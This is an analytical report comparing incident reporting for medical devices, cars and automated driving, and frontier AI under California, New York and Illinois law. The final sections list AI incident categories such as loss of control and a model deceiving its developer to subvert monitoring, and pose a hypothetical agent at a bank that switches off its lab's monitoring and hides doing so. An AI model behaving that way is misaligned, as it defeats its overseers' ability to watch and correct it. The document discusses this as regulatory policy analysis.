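Articles on device safety often state that only about 0.5% of adverse events reach the FDA, but they differ on where the figure came from. In *Hearing on the Safety of Medical Devices and FDA Oversight*, Resnic (2011) told a Senate committee that it was an estimate by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. He cited a 1996 article by Gross and Kessler. Resnic and Majithia (2017) credited a report by a US inspector general. An Australian paper from 2019 credits the FDA itself, and *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* presents the figure as a fact about 1996.

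The 0.5% figure most likely comes from a GAO survey about events in 1984. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) reported that 99% of the problems in the survey had not reached the FDA. "Less than 1 percent" seems to have become 0.5% later, perhaps in the 1996 article.

Chelimsky (1987), in *Medical Devices*, explained the method to a House subcommittee. The GAO chose ten kinds of device that a panel of experts expected to cause problems, including infusion pumps, heart valves and anaesthesia machines. It asked staff at a nationally representative sample of hospitals to describe a significant problem with one of them. If a hospital had reported the problem to an outside organisation, the GAO contacted that organisation and then each later recipient, until it reached the FDA or found that the report had gone no further. Scaled up to all the hospitals the sample represented, the answers gave an estimate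 of 1,175 problems.

| Stage | Share of the problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff described the problem | 100% | 1,175 |
| The hospital had told any outside organisation | 51% | 593 |
| The manufacturer had a record in its central files | 12% | 141 |
| The FDA had a record | Less than 1% | Fewer than 12 |

In the 1980s, hospitals often reported device problems by telling someone in the field, but much of the information never reached the manufacturer's head office. Hospitals made 83% of their outside reports orally and often dealt with manufacturers through sales representatives or other intermediaries. Of the reports meant for manufacturers, 54% went only to regional offices, which may not have forwarded them.

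Hospitals were almost twice as likely to report a problem to an outside organisation if the device was under a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement, presumably because they wanted a repair or a replacement. They were less likely to report a problem that had injured a patient than one that had not, and the incidents they did not report outside the hospital included a death.

The survey is weak evidence about the present system, and it does not show that manufacturers now leave out 99% of the events they are required to report. It covers 1984, and the reporting rule for manufacturers did not take effect until that December. It also counted any problem that hospital staff considered significant. Only 9% of the problems involved an injury and 37% the potential for serious injury or death, so more than half would probably not be reportable today.

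In the early years of mandatory reporting, only about 25% of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year, according to GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989). GAO could not say how many of the rest had broken the rule, because some may have had nothing to report.

### Ventilators in Australia

Craig, O'Meley and Carter (2019), in *The Need for Greater Reporting of Medical Device Incidents*, made a more recent estimate for Australia. All three worked for the country's device regulator. They chose ventilators because hospitals watch them closely and they are easy to count. One large public health service had 200 ventilators, each of which failed once a year on average. The service had reported none of these failures to the regulator. Australia had about 4,170 ventilators in intensive care. At the same failure rate, the regulator should have heard of around 4,000 failures a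 year, but it received an average of 15 reports, less than 0.4% of that number.

The similarity to 0.5% is probably a coincidence, because this estimate also counts every failure, and Craig and colleagues could not determine how many had harmed or might have harmed a patient. The failure rate comes from a single health service. But even if only one failure in 20 had been dangerous, the regulator should have received about 200 reports a year.

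The repair records give a rough idea of how many failures field staff could have reported. The health service's own engineers repaired 66% of the failed ventilators, and the manufacturer may never have known about these. Service contractors repaired 29%, and 5% went for repair under warranty. If the same proportions held nationally, outside technicians dealt with about 1,400 failed ventilators a year. Some of these technicians may have worked for independent repair firms, but manufacturers' staff must have seen many more than 15 failures.

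Craig and colleagues made a similar estimate for surgical mesh used to treat incontinence and prolapse. Suppliers had delivered about 151,000 of these implants in Australia since 1998. Published studies put the risk of serious injury at roughly 10%, which would mean about 15,000 injuries. By May 2017 the regulator had received 249 reports, under 2% of that number. The estimate is rough, since some women had several implants and surgeons may not have used every one supplied. But after a Senate inquiry drew attention to the problem, about 2,400 women described their injuries to a health charity, so at least some of the unreported injuries were certainly real.

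Training can increase reporting while it lasts. The Australian regulator taught staff at two hospitals what to report and how. Reports from one hospital rose tenfold, then returned to the old level in the year after training stopped. At the other, where managers gave the project little support, reports did not rise. The FDA had better results with MedSun, a network of more than 350 hospitals and other facilities that it set up to overcome underreporting. According to GAO, the FDA had received 0.045 reports per hospital before MedSun, whereas hospitals in the network sent an average of 7.5 a year. Hospitals that join such a network are probably keener to report than most, so other hospitals might not match this rate even with the same help.

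### Dependence on manufacturers

Manufacturers sent 96.6% of the 7.8 million records that entered MAUDE between 1997 and 2018. Physicians reporting directly to the FDA sent 0.09%, and patients and their families sent the agency almost five times as many reports as physicians did. Israel's regulator also gets most of its reports from companies, but hospitals and other medical institutions there send 3.3% to 8.6% of reports, compared with about 0.5% in the United States, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*.

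Manufacturers file 96.6% of the American reports partly because hospitals have to report only deaths to the FDA and don't have to report malfunctions to anyone. In many cases, a nurse, doctor or patient told the company about the problem, and the company then filed the report. Information about a failure therefore usually reaches the FDA through the company that made the device, and field staff are one of the main ways the company learns of it.

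Hospitals do not always report even deaths. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) compared the death reports that manufacturers sent the FDA in fiscal years 1992 to 1995 with those from hospitals and other facilities. The facilities had not reported about 5,000 deaths that manufacturers had, though some of these may not have met the legal test for reporting by facilities. GAO could find the gap only because Congress had required two parties to report the same deaths. Only the manufacturer has a duty to report malfunctions to the FDA, so no similar comparison is possible for them.

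In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise could break down. By the time it told the FDA, the company had accumulated thousands of reports of adverse events, according to a ProPublica and Pittsburgh Post-Gazette investigation described by MedTech Dive. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, published by the Washington think tank CEPR, uses Philips to argue that the system works only if manufacturers behave well. This criticism is fair, but the alternatives also have gaps, because patients used many of these machines at home, where neither a hospital nor a company representative was watching.

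### Summary reports and the backlog

For about two decades, MAUDE also left out many events that manufacturers had reported. In the late 1990s, the FDA began letting some manufacturers send summaries instead of individual reports. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, a manufacturer could apply for an exemption covering one well-known problem with one well-known product. It then reported each case as a set of codes without a written account, and the FDA analysed the codes for trends. Any event outside the exemption still needed an ordinary report.

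The FDA had a reasonable motive. After the 1990 law, manufacturers sent it almost four times as many reports as in the preceding four years, and the agency gave priority to deaths and serious injuries. According to GAO's 1997 report, almost 50,000 malfunction reports waited nearly two years for processing and review. Yet malfunctions are the events most likely to give a warning before anyone is hurt. Once the FDA understands a fault, more written descriptions of it are of little use.

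But the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, so people outside the agency could not use them. A surgeon comparing two implants could have found fewer reports on one of them because its manufacturer had an exemption. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old summaries. The quarterly malfunction summaries it has allowed since 2018 do go into MAUDE, but one entry may cover many malfunctions, so the number of entries still does not equal the number of events.

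### Problems that the reports did reveal

The FDA uses the reports despite these gaps. Everhart and colleagues, quoted by BMJ Group, acknowledge that MAUDE often informs the agency's safety actions. According to GAO, the FDA has also said that reports from MedSun hospitals have added substantially to its understanding of device problems.

Recalls offer a rough test of whether reporting gave early warning. GAO's *Examination of Selected Medical Device Recall Cases* found that almost half of the most serious recalls had no associated device report, which GAO considered a reason to doubt that it did. Still, slightly more than half had a report only a few years after the rule took effect, although GAO's figure does not establish that the report came before the recall or prompted it.

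Individual reports are most useful for failures that are too rare or too slow for a clinical trial to catch. A lymphoma linked to breast implants, for example, takes eight years to appear on average and affects between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 patients. By July 2018 the Australian regulator had collected 75 confirmed cases. It had found 38 in medical publications and received 25 from implant suppliers, but only seven from surgeons. Because it collected cases from every supplier, it could see a pattern that might not have been visible for any single implant model.

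Reports are less useful for showing how common a problem is, because MAUDE does not record how many devices are in use. In March 2007 Medtronic told doctors that it had received some reports of fractures in its Sprint Fidelis lead, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart. The fault was real, but Medtronic judged its size from a registry of 100 patients and concluded that the lead was performing like other leads. Resnic calls this analysis severely underpowered. A later analysis found that 1.7% of the leads had fractured after 40 months, a rate at which Medtronic could have expected about two fractures among 100 patients. Medtronic recalled the lead in October 2007, after it had sold 268,000 worldwide and fractures had possibly contributed to five deaths.

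The later analysis, by the cardiologist Robert Hauser, applied automated monitoring to patient records from four medical centres and detected the fault 14 months earlier than the usual methods. The national registries of Australia and of England and Wales revealed the high failure rate of an artificial hip made by DePuy by recording how many patients needed another operation. Resnic and the editorial published with Everhart's study both favour this kind of active surveillance. It depends on someone deciding beforehand which outcomes to record, but a written report can describe a failure that nobody had thought of.

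### Few reports on software

Stand-alone software rarely appears in the database. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* (Ceross and Bergmann, 2021) found 215 adverse events for 2015 to 2019 involving programs that are themselves medical devices, without any hardware, compared with 5.1 million for all devices.

One reason is that there were few such products. Ceross and Bergmann identified only 515 among the 2.6 million devices registered between 2014 and 2020. This software made up about 0.02% of the devices but had only 0.004% of the reports, roughly a fifth of what its share of devices would predict. This is only a hint that software failures go unreported more often than others, because the two periods do not quite match and a registered product may have one user or a million. Software may also do less harm than an implant.

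The count also leaves out most of the software in hospitals, because Ceross and Bergmann searched for FDA product codes with the word "software" in their names. If the program inside an infusion pump fails, the manufacturer will normally report it as a pump failure, so the count would have missed the many flaws in BD's Alaris software.

### Reports on machine-learning devices

A few products account for the large majority of reports on medical devices that use machine learning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 such devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A laboratory system for identifying bacteria had 319 of the reports and a blood glucose monitor had 275, together 63% of the total. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without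 AI. Its breakdown by product type gives a lower figure, 82% for the four largest types, but on either figure most of the 823 devices had no reports.

The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the worst. Their manufacturers may be unusually conscientious, and some of the glucose monitor's reports involved mistakes such as using expired test strips. A system that sends patients' alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both cases an emergency alert failed to reach the right person.

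The reports were also less complete than those on other devices.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Location matters more for AI than for most devices, because a model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Some companies tried to find out more. The maker of the glucose monitor, for example, wrote in one report that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its representatives.

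Babic and colleagues also criticise how companies classified events, but one of their examples seems to show the rule working. A patient received a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis, then later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported an injury, then investigated and attributed the event to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. Babic and colleagues consider the injury classification inaccurate, but Part 803 also covers human error. A company that reported only proven faults in the algorithm would leave out many of the ways people come to harm from AI.

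Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared reports with recalls for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They also searched the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

| Where the device had a report or notice | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
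| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Of the 52 devices with a report in MAUDE, 14 (27%) were recalled, so a report is informative. Some of these reports may have arrived only after the recall, however, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Their manufacturers presumably learned of the faults in other ways, such as their own testing. Of all 903 devices, 552 were eligible for the current summary reporting of malfunctions, including 37 of the 43 recalled devices.

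### AI failures that do not fit the form

A device report describes one event, usually involving one patient, but some AI failures are visible only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 turn out to be ill. The model is badly wrong, since about 80 should have been ill. But no single case proves it, because an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of being healthy, so a doctor who sees one healthy patient has no malfunction to report.

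The same difficulty arises when a model becomes less accurate over time. In concept drift, the relationship between the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts changes, for instance because a hospital starts using a general admissions tool to allocate intensive care beds. In covariate shift, that relationship stays the same but the patients differ from those in the training data. Staff may notice only that the tool has become less helpful and stop using it, which nobody would normally report.

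Unequal accuracy between patient groups is also hard to detect from individual cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer tool that looks for strong contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin. It would wrongly flag harmless moles more often in paler patients, but each false alarm would look like an ordinary error. Detecting the pattern requires comparing error rates between groups, and the report form has no place for that.

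Babic and colleagues say manufacturers have no means of reporting drift because it is not an adverse event, which may be slightly too strong. A device that falls short of its labelling has malfunctioned, so a company that found its model had dropped below its advertised accuracy might well have to report it if the errors could cause serious harm. The greater obstacle is that a company can only report a drop in accuracy if it has measured the accuracy.

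They propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update on changes to a model's training data, the conditions in which customers use it and its performance, both overall and for different groups of patients. The manufacturer would often need the hospital's help to measure performance, since only the hospital knows which patients turned out to be ill. A vendor employee who worked inside the hospital and had access to patient records could compare the model's output with patients' diagnoses, but only if the job included reviewing results across hundreds of patients as well as fixing the individual errors that staff complained about.

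## Car makers' field reports and automated-driving crash reports

American car makers must also report what their field staff learn, but the law gives them less discretion than it gives device makers. Since 2003 their regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has collected counts and copies of field reports every quarter. Since 2021 it has also required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving, so its rules already cover an AI product.

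### Field reports under the TREAD Act

Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in October 2000, after fatal failures of Firestone tyres. NHTSA issued its early-warning rule under the Act in 2002 (49 CFR Part 579). According to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*, manufacturers must report every quarter on production and on incidents involving death or injury. They must also give the numbers of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports.

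NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* defines a field report as "a communication in writing", on paper or electronic, from a dealer or an employee or representative of the manufacturer. The report concerns a failure or other performance problem in a vehicle that has left the manufacturer's control. It counts whether or not anyone has verified the problem or the company thinks the report has merit.

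Manufacturers must also send NHTSA copies of the field reports that their own employees and representatives write, but not dealers' reports. NHTSA's *49 C.F.R. Subpart C* requires a copy if the report contains "any assessment of an alleged failure" in a listed vehicle system, or if it involves a fire or a rollover. If a service manager examined a car after a complaint about its brakes and wrote that the brakes were fine and the driver had pressed the wrong pedal, the manufacturer would still have to send a copy.

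Honda's field reports came from two databases. One held reports by district parts and service managers, and the other recorded dealers' calls to a technical help line and the help Honda's field engineers gave. These records are similar to the service records in which BD's reportable failures were recorded but not read. Under a rule like the one for car makers, BD would have had to send the FDA many of its technicians' notes without first deciding which ones described a danger, and the FDA would have had to find the dangerous ones itself.

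The rule allows long delays. According to NHTSA, quarterly reports are due 60 days after the quarter ends, and copies of field reports are due 15 days after that. If a Honda field engineer wrote a report on 2 January, the copy would be due in mid-June. NHTSA also keeps field reports confidential, so outside researchers cannot study them as Everhart and colleagues studied MAUDE.

The definition also covers only written communications. A driver's remark to a service manager does not become a field report until the manager writes it down, whereas a nurse's spoken remark to a technician can start a device maker's reporting deadline. A car maker could therefore reduce its field reports by encouraging staff to telephone instead of writing.

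### Honda's 1,729 missing reports

From July 2003 to June 2014, Honda left 1,729 cases of death or injury out of its reports to NHTSA, according to *Honda will pay $70 million in fines for not reporting* (Nawaguna, 2015). It did report 1,114 cases, or 39% of the total, according to *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million* (Americus Times-Recorder).

The rule on deaths and injuries covers written claims for compensation or other relief and written notices alleging that a defect caused the harm, but it exempts spoken claims. Klein (2014), a lawyer who audited Honda's reporting at the company's request, defended this exemption in *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*. Klein asked whether a car maker should have to report an injury that one of its sales staff heard about at a neighbourhood barbecue, and thought a duty to report such remarks could be unworkable,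 but the device rule imposes roughly that duty on device makers.

Honda's law department kept its files in a database with one date field for spoken claims and another for written ones. A program selected files for NHTSA by checking whether the written-claim field contained a date. Many files began with a phone call and gained a letter or other document later, but staff often did not fill in the second date, so the program skipped those files. Neither the staff nor the people who wrote their manual knew that the program depended on that field.

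A second fault was in how the program matched Honda's hundreds of problem codes to about 20 categories in NHTSA's rule. "Lack of anti-lock brakes" had a match but the general heading "brakes" did not, so the program also skipped files in which staff had chosen only the heading. Together, the two faults accounted for 431 of the missing incidents.

The other 1,298, or 75%, were missing because Honda read "notice received by a manufacturer" as excluding any document that its own employees or contractors had gone out and obtained. Honda's *Response to NHTSA's November 3, 2014 Special Order* (2014) gives the example of an employee who investigates an incident and collects the police report. Honda did not count that report as a notice, although it would have counted an unprompted written allegation from the driver. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Honda, the company acknowledged that its reading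 had incorrectly excluded such documents.

Klein found no deliberate concealment. The program had also skipped files on pressure washers and rototillers, which Honda had no duty to report, and the missing car files were spread across models roughly in line with sales. This is good evidence that the database faults were accidental, even though Klein's firm regularly worked for Honda. It is weaker evidence that Honda didn't deliberately conceal the other 1,298 incidents, because Honda had chosen an interpretation that reduced what it had to report.

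Honda missed two chances to correct the problem earlier. An employee noticed the trouble with the date field in 2011, but Honda said there was apparently no follow-up. In late 2011 or early 2012, two NHTSA employees compared Honda's quarterly reports with a list it had supplied for a separate investigation of Takata air bags. About half a dozen deaths and injuries on the list were missing from the reports. Honda told its staff to enter every new claim as written, which largely fixed the date problem for new files. But it searched the old files only for cases where both dates were blank, and found just over 100. Nobody gave the two NHTSA employees a full answer. Klein suggested that everyone who knew of the problem may have thought somebody else was dealing with it, and recommended putting one person in charge.

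Eight of the missing incidents involved ruptured Takata air bags. Klein found that Honda had told NHTSA about them through the separate investigation. The most common allegation in the first 396 files Klein analysed, made in 166 of them, was that an air bag had failed to deploy.

Honda agreed to two penalties of $35 million each, one for not reporting the deaths and injuries and the other for leaving out certain warranty claims and customer campaigns. The first penalty comes to about $20,000 per missing incident, compared with about $35,000 per missing report in the Ancure settlement. Honda paid in January 2015. According to NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2016), the agency closed the case in April 2016 after Honda met its obligations, which included two outside audits. Honda also began reporting spoken claims, which the rule does not require.

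### The order on automated-driving crashes

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can control steering and speed together, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028, three years after it was issued.

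The order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named and served with it. They include car makers, developers of driving software, suppliers such as Nvidia and Mobileye, and companies that operate automated vehicles. Private drivers do not have to report. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. Each company must still make sure that someone reports, so a software developer cannot assume that the car maker will.

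A crash is reportable only if the system was on at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it began. This window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the driver took over just before the impact. The reporting deadline depends on what happened in the crash.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
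| A vehicle towed away | 5 calendar days | No report for this alone |
| Property damage expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | 15th of the next month | No report |

The 5-day reporting period starts when the company has notice, which the order defines as information received from any internal or external source, in any form, about an actual or alleged incident. The definition expressly includes spoken information, media reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified them. If a robotaxi knocked down a cyclist and a bystander told one of the company's technicians on Tuesday 3 March 2026, the report would probably be due on Sunday 8 March, because weekends do not extend the period.

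Crash reporting does not require anyone to decide whether the software caused the crash. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it defined a crash broadly and objectively to reduce companies' need to make subjective judgements.

Earlier versions of the reporting rules were stricter. Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes a requirement that companies report serious crashes within one day and send an update after ten. Companies now send updates only when they learn something materially new, and they no longer have to file a monthly report if they have had no crashes. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

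### Telemetry and Tesla's late reports

Cars can automatically send their makers data over mobile networks. This telemetry can alert a company to a crash that no customer or employee has mentioned, so it serves some of the same purposes as a device maker's field staff, but it can also fail without anybody noticing.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla on 19 August 2025, according to the agency's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were subject to the one-day or five-day limit. It submitted some in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. NHTSA (2025) attributed the timing to a problem with Tesla's data collection, which the company said it had fixed.

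NHTSA's first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), is dated 25 September and lists 123 reports. In it, the agency asks about system outages and faulty communication modules in the cars. It also asks when Tesla first received notice of each incident and, for some reports, when an employee first learned of it. These dates can differ if crash data sit unread on a server. The order counts "vehicle reports" as notice, so on a plain reading the deadline runs from when the data arrive. AI companies that store their customers' logs could face the same question about when they received notice.

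Tesla gave "Employee Notification" and "Employee Verbal Notification" as its source for some of the late reports. So even a company with extensive telemetry learned of some crashes from employees. The letter does not include the number of such crashes or the employees' jobs.

NHTSA sent Tesla a revised letter on 10 October. In the first letter, it had asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that Tesla knew of from consumer claims but had not reported. In the revision, it instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits whose allegations its telemetry does not support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. According to a newspaper, Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver, but the driver's drunkenness would not exempt Tesla from reporting it if the system was on in the 30 seconds before the crash.

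Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty since then, so it is still unclear whether the faults in data collection explain all the delays.

Telemetry can miss some of the worst crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal point out in a letter published by Markey's office (2026) that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, which has reportedly happened in several fatal cases. The company may then hear of the crash only from a relative, a lawyer, the police or a technician who examines the wreck. NHTSA's definition of notice covers these sources, and the agency stressed in 2026 that notice is not limited to telemetry. This is a reason to keep a duty to report incidents that people tell the company about, even when its products send incident data automatically.

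### Cruise's incomplete reports

In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, causing serious injuries. Cruise reported the crash, but NHTSA asserted in its *Consent Order* with the company that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day reports, despite knowing about it when it filed them.

Under the order, dated 26 September 2024, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million and submit a plan for improving its reports. It also had to meet NHTSA every quarter for two years, with an optional third year, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. The two years ended in September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an extension. Cruise had meanwhile reviewed its other reports and added details to four, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also admitted filing a false report in a November 2024 agreement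 with federal prosecutors.

The omission had much the same effect as the list of 55 complaints that Endovascular Technologies gave to an FDA inspector. In both cases the regulator knew there was a problem but had a misleading account of how bad it was. A rule that defines reportable crashes precisely does not prevent this, because somebody at the company still writes the description. Cruise suffered more from the crash and its aftermath than from the fine. California suspended its licence, and the company recalled its driving system, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*.

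### What NHTSA does with the crash reports

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to choose which crashes to investigate. It said in 2026 that reports on Level 2 systems had informed "numerous" investigations, but it did not say how many, or how many of them had led to recalls. After reviewing thousands of reports, it concluded that reports of minor collisions were less likely to be useful, which is partly why it stopped requiring some of them in 2025.

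The reports cannot show which company's system is safest, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles have travelled. MAUDE also lacks data on how many devices are in use and how often they are used. NHTSA says on its page about the data that it has also found that some companies mislabelled Level 2 systems as fully automated, or fully automated systems as Level 2.

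Most of the information is public, but a company can ask to keep its written description of the crash confidential. According to the two senators, Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. This makes it hard for outsiders to check a report for the kind of omission Cruise made.

The order does not require companies to report near misses. The senators cite former Tesla employees who labelled video from customers' cars and told Reuters that they had repeatedly seen dangerous driving, including cars that nearly struck children. These employees saw the product fail in use, much as field staff do, but Tesla had nothing to report under the order unless there was a crash. A similar failure in a medical device could well have been a reportable malfunction. When commenters asked NHTSA about near misses in 2026, it replied that including them would increase the burden on companies.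 The agency left the order unchanged and plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Reporting by category and by judgement

The three American rules divide the work between company and regulator differently.

| | Medical devices | Early-warning rule for cars | Automated-driving order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The company judges that the device may have contributed to serious harm, or that a malfunction could cause it | A written claim, notice or field report in a listed category | A crash with listed features while the system was on |
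| Spoken information | Counts | Does not count as a claim, notice or field report | Counts |
| A dangerous failure that harms nobody | Reportable | Copied to NHTSA if field staff write a report on it | Not reportable without a crash |
| Usual deadline | 30 calendar days | 60 days after the quarter, plus 15 for copies | 5 calendar days or the 15th of the next month |

Reporting by category has the advantage that outsiders can check it. A company cannot justify failing to report by blaming the driver, and it cannot investigate only the complaints it has already judged reportable, as BD did with Pyxis. NHTSA found Honda's omissions by comparing two lists and Tesla's delays by comparing two dates. FDA inspectors had to visit BD and read its complaint files to find its reporting failures.

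It is also quick to apply. Klein's reviewers went through about 2,300 Honda files in less than a week using five criteria, such as whether the vehicle was under ten years old. NHTSA estimates that complying with the automated-driving order takes all the companies together 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees. That is little time for an industry of this size, although it excludes whatever the companies spend on collecting the data.

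Such a rule still requires judgement. At Honda, that judgement went into the definitions and the software, where fewer people could see it. Klein's reviewers found about 400 reportable incidents in their first review, then almost 1,300 more in largely the same files because they had changed their definition of "notice". A device company's mistaken decision usually affects one event or one type of event, whereas a mistake in a category or a line of code can exclude hundreds of incidents over a decade.

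The approach also depends on describing the important events in advance. This works well for crashes, because people rarely dispute whether an air bag deployed or a vehicle was towed. It would work less well for a system that drafts documents, where a harmful error may look like any other until somebody checks what happened to the patient or customer. Field reports come closer to solving this problem because the requirement covers a type of document, in which the employee can describe any failure. But the regulator then receives far more material than it needs, much of it about faults that endanger nobody.

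A car manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect in its vehicles must tell NHTSA, whether or not any crash fell into a reportable category.

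## AI incident laws and whose knowledge starts the clock

Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has two sets of rules, one of which it has postponed. Like the car rules, all of these laws list the kinds of incident that must be reported, but the state laws mostly list catastrophes. None of the laws adopts the medical device rule's principle that a company knows whatever any of its employees knows.

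### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The three state laws are very similar. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a substantially amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The amended text defines incidents in the same words as California's SB 53, and Illinois's SB 315 follows both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models operate across the country.

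The duty to report falls on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A hospital, a consultancy or a services firm that only uses somebody else's model normally has no duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, like the other two laws, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

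1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

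A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

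Deception is the only item on the list that can be reportable before any harm is done. Loss of control becomes reportable after just one injury, but New York and Illinois do not define the term. It presumably covers an agent that keeps working after its user tells it to stop. It presumably does not cover a model that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, because that model is doing what its user asked, even though it does it badly.

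It is not certain which companies the California law covers. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), presumably because companies rarely publish how much computing they use in training. New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to register. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so.

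### What starts the deadline

A California developer has 15 days after "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators just before the final vote. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The other two states have the same 24-hour rule.

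New York allows only 72 hours for ordinary reports. Under the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the period starts with a determination that an incident has occurred, or when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, which is close to the device rule's "reasonably suggests" test. At least in Illinois, then, a developer cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion. A New York developer might argue that it can wait for its own determination, but then the reasonable-belief test would have no purpose.

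Suppose a lab's deployment engineer finds on 1 March 2027 that an agent at a bank has been switching off the lab's monitoring and hiding that it did so. The lab's safety team studies the case and decides on 12 March that it is a critical safety incident. If the engineer's knowledge counts, the report is due on 4 March in New York and Illinois and on 16 March in California. If only the safety team's conclusion counts, those deadlines become 15 March and 27 March.

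The engineer's discovery might not be enough to start the clock. An engineer at a bank can see that an agent hid something, but may be unable to judge whether this materially increases the risk of 50 deaths. The device rule handles a similar problem with its 5-day reports by counting only the knowledge of managers and specialists. The state laws do not address this problem.

### Employees, affiliates and contractors

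The reporting sections of the three state laws refer to what "a frontier developer" discovers or learns, without mentioning its employees. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their duties, so a lab would struggle to argue that it didn't know what its own engineer saw. It could still argue, as a device maker could not under Part 803, that the engineer's duties were to build a tool for the bank and that assessing catastrophic risk was somebody else's job.

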